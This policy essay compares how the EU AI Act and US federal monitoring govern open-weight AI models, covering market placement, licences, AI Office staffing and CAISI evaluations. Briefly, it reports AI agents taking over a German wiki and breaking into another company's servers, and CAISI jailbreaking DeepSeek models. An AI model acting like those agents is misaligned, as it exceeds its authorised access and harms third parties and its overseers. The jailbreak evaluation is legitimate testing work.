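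The Commission has already used that law alongside the AI Act. On 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It can question these companies directly because they run very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most smaller hosts.

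These steps would work best for very large models, because few people can run them at home. Even then, a criminal group or a foreign government could keep its copy and rent or buy the hardware to run it. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, taking down uploads would mainly slow its spread.

### Developers outside the EU

Uploading a model to a public hub places it on the EU market, so a developer that has never opened an office or sold anything in Europe can have all the duties of a provider.

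Providers based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative must answer the AI Office's questions, but Article 101 allows fines only against providers. Failing to appoint a representative is a breach, but any fine for it would also fall on the provider abroad.

National courts in the member states can enforce a Commission fine, so a company with European bank accounts, offices or customers has assets or income at risk. Meta and Google are in this position, as is Alibaba, which runs data centres in Germany. A small laboratory that gives away its weights may have nothing in the EU for a court to seize, and courts outside the EU generally don't enforce foreign fines.

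Data protection authorities have already faced this problem. In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million. Clearview had no European establishment and denied that EU law applied to it. The Dutch authority fined Clearview a further €30.5 million in 2024 and noted that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

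An open-weight developer may still want to sell API access in Europe or find European investors, and an unpaid fine would make both harder. European companies may also avoid a model whose provider is defying the Commission. These pressures have little effect on a developer that wants only to publish its weights.

### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withholds the licence for the multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This covers both published versions, Scout and Maverick, which process images as well as text. The restriction doesn't apply to people who use a product that contains the models.

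Meta's terms probably don't take Llama 4 off the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must clearly and unequivocally exclude both distribution and use in the EU for a model to count as off the market. Meta's terms let an American company build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Paris, so the model can still reach European users. On that reading, Meta is still the provider.

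Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models goes further. It covers the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids use of the models or their outputs outside that territory. These terms come much closer to meeting the Commission's test, although Europeans can still download the weights if the download page doesn't block them.

If a developer properly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. A Czech company that did this with a model whose licence forbids all use in the EU would break the licence and take on the provider's duties, including summarising training content that it never saw. If the model has systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

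The rule gives the Commission a company in Europe that it can fine, but that company may know little more about the model's training than the Commission does. The company could avoid this problem by choosing another model, which is probably the rule's main effect. The rule doesn't affect people who download the weights for private use, because they don't place anything on the market.

The exclusion has had little practical effect for Llama 4 so far. Meta's figures of 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout give roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk. Maverick used fewer tokens. Both models are also old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. The exclusion would matter much more for a model above the threshold, because a developer not covered by the Act would have no duty under it to assess the risks before publishing.

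### Models used only in-house

It is less clear what the Commission can demand about models that a company never releases. The question came up after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* starts from the opposite premise, that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market.

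Parts of the Act support each view. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act doesn't cover the summer's tests. But the same paragraph excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, though its developer would say it had planned a laboratory test.

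Recital 97 suggests another limit. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use isn't exempt.

The dispute affects open-weight models in two ways. First, a developer may keep a very large model private and use it to train the smaller one it publishes, and it is unclear whether the large model is then "essential" to a product. Second, every open-weight model is in-house until its developer uploads it, so a broad exemption for in-house models would also weaken the Commission's power to examine an open-weight model before release.

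### Staff, expertise and the Omnibus

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, although other parts of the Office also work on models.

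The Office can also draw on outsiders from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's 60 members met on 9 October to discuss loss of control, self-improving AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring models. The Commission can appoint members directly to evaluate a model, but few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies whose models they would be testing.

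Forty specialists can probably read the replies to the August requests and examine a few models closely, but they can't follow every large open-weight release and its popular derivatives. The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not the Office or OpenAI, discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. The Office will depend even more on outside researchers for open-weight models, since they can run the same tests as its staff.

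In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask for the means to verify what providers declare, such as their compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. Verification seems more urgent, because an order based on a provider's mistaken figures could target the wrong model.

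The Digital Omnibus kept the August 2026 start date for the Commission's powers over models but expanded the Office's duties. The Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also shares responsibility for the new ban on sexual images. Christoph warned in May that the extra supervision would worsen the Office's staff shortage.

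The new division of work suits closed models better than open ones. If Mistral offers a chat assistant based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Spanish bank downloads the same weights and builds its own assistant, a Spanish authority normally supervises the assistant while the Office supervises the model. When something goes wrong, the Spanish authority may have to ask the Office for information about the model, and the Office may have to ask the Spanish authority how the bank was using it.

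## How the EU regime differs from US monitoring

No US federal law requires a developer to tell the government about a powerful open-weight model before publishing it. Federal policy has been to watch such models and decide later whether to restrict them. The fullest argument for this policy is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and internet policy.

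President Biden requested the report in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and NTIA published it nine months later, after reading 332 public comments. NTIA considered restricting open weights, leaving them alone or even promoting them, and monitoring them while building the capacity to respond. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

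### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

In July 2024, NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already find online. That finding has aged, since both open and closed models are now far more capable. NTIA's other reasons depend less on the models of the time:

- A ban would stop outside researchers from studying the models, so the government would lose much of the evidence it needed.
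- Developers in other countries could go on publishing weights, so the risk would persist whatever the US did.
- Courts might protect the publication of weights as free speech under the First Amendment.

It is still unsettled whether the First Amendment limits how the US can regulate model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The EU has no equally strong constitutional obstacle to regulating weights.

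NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because it would leave the government less able to understand the risks or prepare for them.

### Marginal risk

NTIA bases its reasoning on *marginal risk*, the risk an open-weight model adds to what is already possible. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater than it would be if the model's weights were private, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models. When the government is considering a restriction, the risk must also exceed that from weights people can already download.

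Suppose a new open-weight model can explain a difficult step in making a toxin. Publishing its weights adds almost no risk if an ordinary web search finds the same explanation, but adds a lot if the only other source is closed models whose providers block such requests.

This test prevents a government from restricting open models for harms it tolerates from other sources. But NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

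The third comparison has a weakness, because the baseline moves with every release. Suppose each new open-weight model lets 5% more people complete a dangerous procedure than the one before. No single release looks serious, but after ten releases the number of people has grown by about 63%:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

A government could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

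The AI Act doesn't apply a marginal-risk test, so a model can count as a systemic-risk model even if it adds little risk because it only matches the best model already available for download.

### Collecting evidence and acting on it

NTIA proposed that the government choose warning signs for each risk, decide what level should cause concern, and list possible responses. It would then collect evidence, evaluate it against those thresholds, and act when a model crosses them.

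A grid in an appendix to the report shows how this could work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a legally unrestricted supplier, officials would consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing. If an average adult could do it despite heavy regulation of the materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict open weights and access to closed models. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists.

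The most useful warning sign would come from closed models. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a capability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. If a closed model can first find serious security flaws in January and open models usually follow six months later, officials have until about July to prepare. They could restrict the release of weights with that ability, or help companies fix the flaws.

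Besides post-release testing, NTIA wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their weights became public, and to require audits where it had the legal power. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

### What became of the federal tools

Executive Order 14110 gave the US government early information by requiring companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters interprets as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

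In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the plan also called for federal evaluations of foreign AI systems. That work went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main team for testing AI models.

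The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. These agreements don't cover every developer, so CAISI usually examines Chinese open-weight models after their public release.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models by jailbreaking them (tricking them into ignoring their safety training). The models complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. These results help companies choose a model, but they are less useful for judging the risk from determined attackers, who can train any downloadable model to stop refusing.

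CAISI has also measured the policymaking runway in more recent work. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The runway for this model was therefore about six months overall but only four for cyberattacks.

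CAISI also looks at how many people use a model. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its.

Officials can sometimes start testing a model before its weights are released. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the British and American testers apparently did at least some of their work in that interval. But Moonshot chose to leave the interval, and CAISI had no power to extend it.

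### The position in late 2026

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that requires officials to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Axios' source said some people involved had pushed for a mandatory system.

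The White House presented the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August. It applies only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026). American and Chinese open-weight models are exempt, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. All three reports rely on unnamed sources. Xinhua adds that an exempt open-weight model might still be reviewed later if its capabilities increased sharply.

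CAISI can still test open-weight models on its own despite the exemption, but their developers have no set procedure for showing them to the government early.

Since August, the administration has continued to support American open-weight models while considering tougher action against Chinese ones. On 24 November, a White House official described its policy as "strong support" for open weights (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). The same month, two Republican-led House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models. Their report recommends building up American alternatives and tightening chip controls (summarised in Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille,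 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Congress could change course. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI.

State laws in California and New York require large developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

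### The two approaches compared

The table compares the AI Act with federal practice as of early December 2026.

| Question | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers attention? | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or a designation | For open weights, CAISI's own choice of which models to test |
| Who must speak first? | The provider | Nobody |
| When? | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, often before training | No deadline; officials usually start after release |
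| What can officials compel? | Documents, access for testing, risk reduction, restriction and withdrawal | Nothing under a law specific to AI models, though general laws such as export controls may apply |
| What follows? | Continuing safety duties, and fines for breaches | A published evaluation, and perhaps a later decision to restrict |
| Are foreign developers covered? | Yes, if they place the model on the EU market | CAISI tests their models, but they have no duties towards it |

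US monitoring falls well short of what NTIA recommended. NTIA called for thresholds with planned responses, criteria for testing before release, and compulsory audits where the law allowed them. The government has since expanded its testing, but it has dropped the compulsory reports and published no thresholds for acting on open weights.

The European Commission has extensive powers but has not announced an evaluation of any particular open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several, although it cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Published test results help companies everywhere, including European ones deciding whether to use a Chinese model.

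### One model, two governments

Suppose a laboratory outside both the EU and the US plans an open-weight model with 80 billion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens:

6 × (80 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That amount of compute is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the old US reporting threshold. The laboratory, which intends to obey EU law, finishes its compute estimate on 1 February 2027, starts training in March and publishes the weights on 1 September.

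The laboratory must give the Commission its compute estimate and explain how it reached it by 15 February. The Commission can also ask whether the laboratory plans to publish the weights and how it will test the model. The US government knows only what it learns from the press, its intelligence agencies or companies that supply the laboratory. It can try to restrict the laboratory's supply of advanced American chips, but if it asks for a safety plan, it can't expect an answer. Biden's order would not have helped, because the model was trained with less compute than the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

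On 1 September, the Commission should know much more. If the laboratory has signed the Code, the AI Office has its safety framework and at least an interim Model Report; otherwise, officials can request equivalent documents. Before the upload, officials could also have tried to stop the release if they had evidence of an apparent breach and an urgent risk. If they didn't act, the laboratory could publish without their approval.

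The US government may first learn the model's capabilities on the same day as everyone else. CAISI can download the weights and start testing immediately. If the laboratory had first offered access through an API, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, CAISI could have started testing before the weights were released.

By 1 December, the EU and the US may know roughly the same amount about the model's capabilities. If CAISI works as fast as it did on GLM-5.2, it will have published an evaluation in September that European officials can also read. But the Commission can demand information that the weights don't reveal, such as training records and the laboratory's internal test results. It can also fine the laboratory for any breach and order it to take down its own upload, though neither the Commission nor the US government can retrieve copies already downloaded. The US government can warn companies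 and keep the model out of federal networks, and it might impose trade restrictions if it finds legal grounds.

The EU's advantage is therefore greatest between February and September, while the laboratory has the only copy of the weights.

That advantage largely disappears if the laboratory ignores EU law. The Commission would then know little more than the US government before the release, and it might struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory with no assets in Europe. It would still have clear grounds to act against the laboratory, whereas the US government would have to find some.

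If the laboratory were Chinese, its own government might decide first whether the weights could be released. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on advanced AI, with criteria that include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, stresses that the rules aren't final. The model in the example is below the compute threshold but might meet another criterion, and it isn't clear how the criteria would combine. If the controls applied, China could block the release of weights that the US would have let anyone download and that the EU could have stopped only in an urgent case.

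### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting want evidence of harm before restricting open-weight models, because the models already bring benefits and the worst harms are mostly predictions. Open-weight models let researchers study AI without a company's permission and let hospitals or banks use it without sending their data to anyone. They also save money. According to Uren, the House committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If the US restricted its own developers, many of these users would probably choose Chinese models, so the restriction would do little for safety.

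Rules written too early may also target the wrong models. NTIA cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many parameters. A threshold based on size would have covered the older model and missed the better one. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, exaggerated when he claimed in August that regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government had finished writing it, but the EU's compute threshold already misses some very capable models.

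A monitoring policy also spares open research from paperwork. A university group can publish a model without hiring a lawyer or worrying about whether someone will misuse it years later. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned the US government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools in a letter signed by companies including Microsoft and Palantir. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose such restrictions, because more open models mean more customers for its chips.

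The argument about research is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to notify. Few universities can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and sending the Commission an estimate costs very little compared with the training run. The argument about burden applies mainly to the full safety assessment, which costs far more than the estimate.

### The case for standing duties

The strongest reason for standing duties is that they provide information while it can still change the outcome. NTIA itself acknowledged that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its developer had released it.

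A government that waits also needs time to create its powers. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it would have about four months to act on cyber capabilities. NTIA took nine months to write its report, and the White House took two months to get from the June order to a voluntary framework. A compulsory scheme would probably need an act of Congress and could be challenged in court. The Commission already has its powers, though some are legally uncertain, so it can use them within days or weeks.

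Standing duties also improve the evidence. A developer knows what its model could do before safety training and which tests it failed, and outsiders can't always reconstruct this from the weights. The House committees had similar trouble finding out who used Chinese models. They relied on OpenRouter's figures, which miss everyone who runs a model on their own computers, and on information from three companies.

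Some leading American developers want compulsory rules too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released. It suspects that business interests are part of the reason, since such rules would favour large companies over cheaper open-source rivals. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. He argues that capable open-weight models could help people use public information to make biological weapons. Both companies sell access to closed models, so their interests are the opposite of Nvidia's.

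The case for reporting duties is weaker if officials don't use the information they receive, and the AI Office's safety unit is too small to study every notification closely.

I think the better position combines parts of both. It is reasonable for a government to wait for evidence before restricting open weights, but I see little reason for it to wait before asking for that evidence. NTIA didn't recommend such a delay, and a duty to report would have supported its plan. The main disagreement is over whether a developer should have to carry out the expensive duties that follow notification when no one has yet shown that its model adds much risk.

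### The objection that both act too late

Both approaches face the objection that even a complete EU file or a thorough US evaluation comes too late once a model's weights are public, and that either approach fails if it misses a single dangerous model.

A defender of monitoring can answer that officials should watch closed models for early warning. The August framework exempts open weights, but it could still help because it lets officials see the strongest closed models before release. If one of them can attack power grids, the government has some months to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same. NTIA also pointed out that many protections don't involve the weights. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, companies can filter malicious emails, and both can make vulnerable systems harder to attack.

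This answer is convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because stockpiling vaccines or changing how laboratories sell materials can take years. The classified benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so officials depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements for early warning of biological risks. If an open-weight developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability, there is no time to prepare before the model is released.

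The EU AI Act's most important duties arguably apply before a model is uploaded, but their effect depends on the provider testing honestly and the AI Office reacting in time. A foreign developer that ignores the Act avoids both checks.

Once a model's weights are public, both the EU and the US have to rely on limiting how people obtain and run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though the developer has lost control. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint, but only for models too large to run on ordinary computers.
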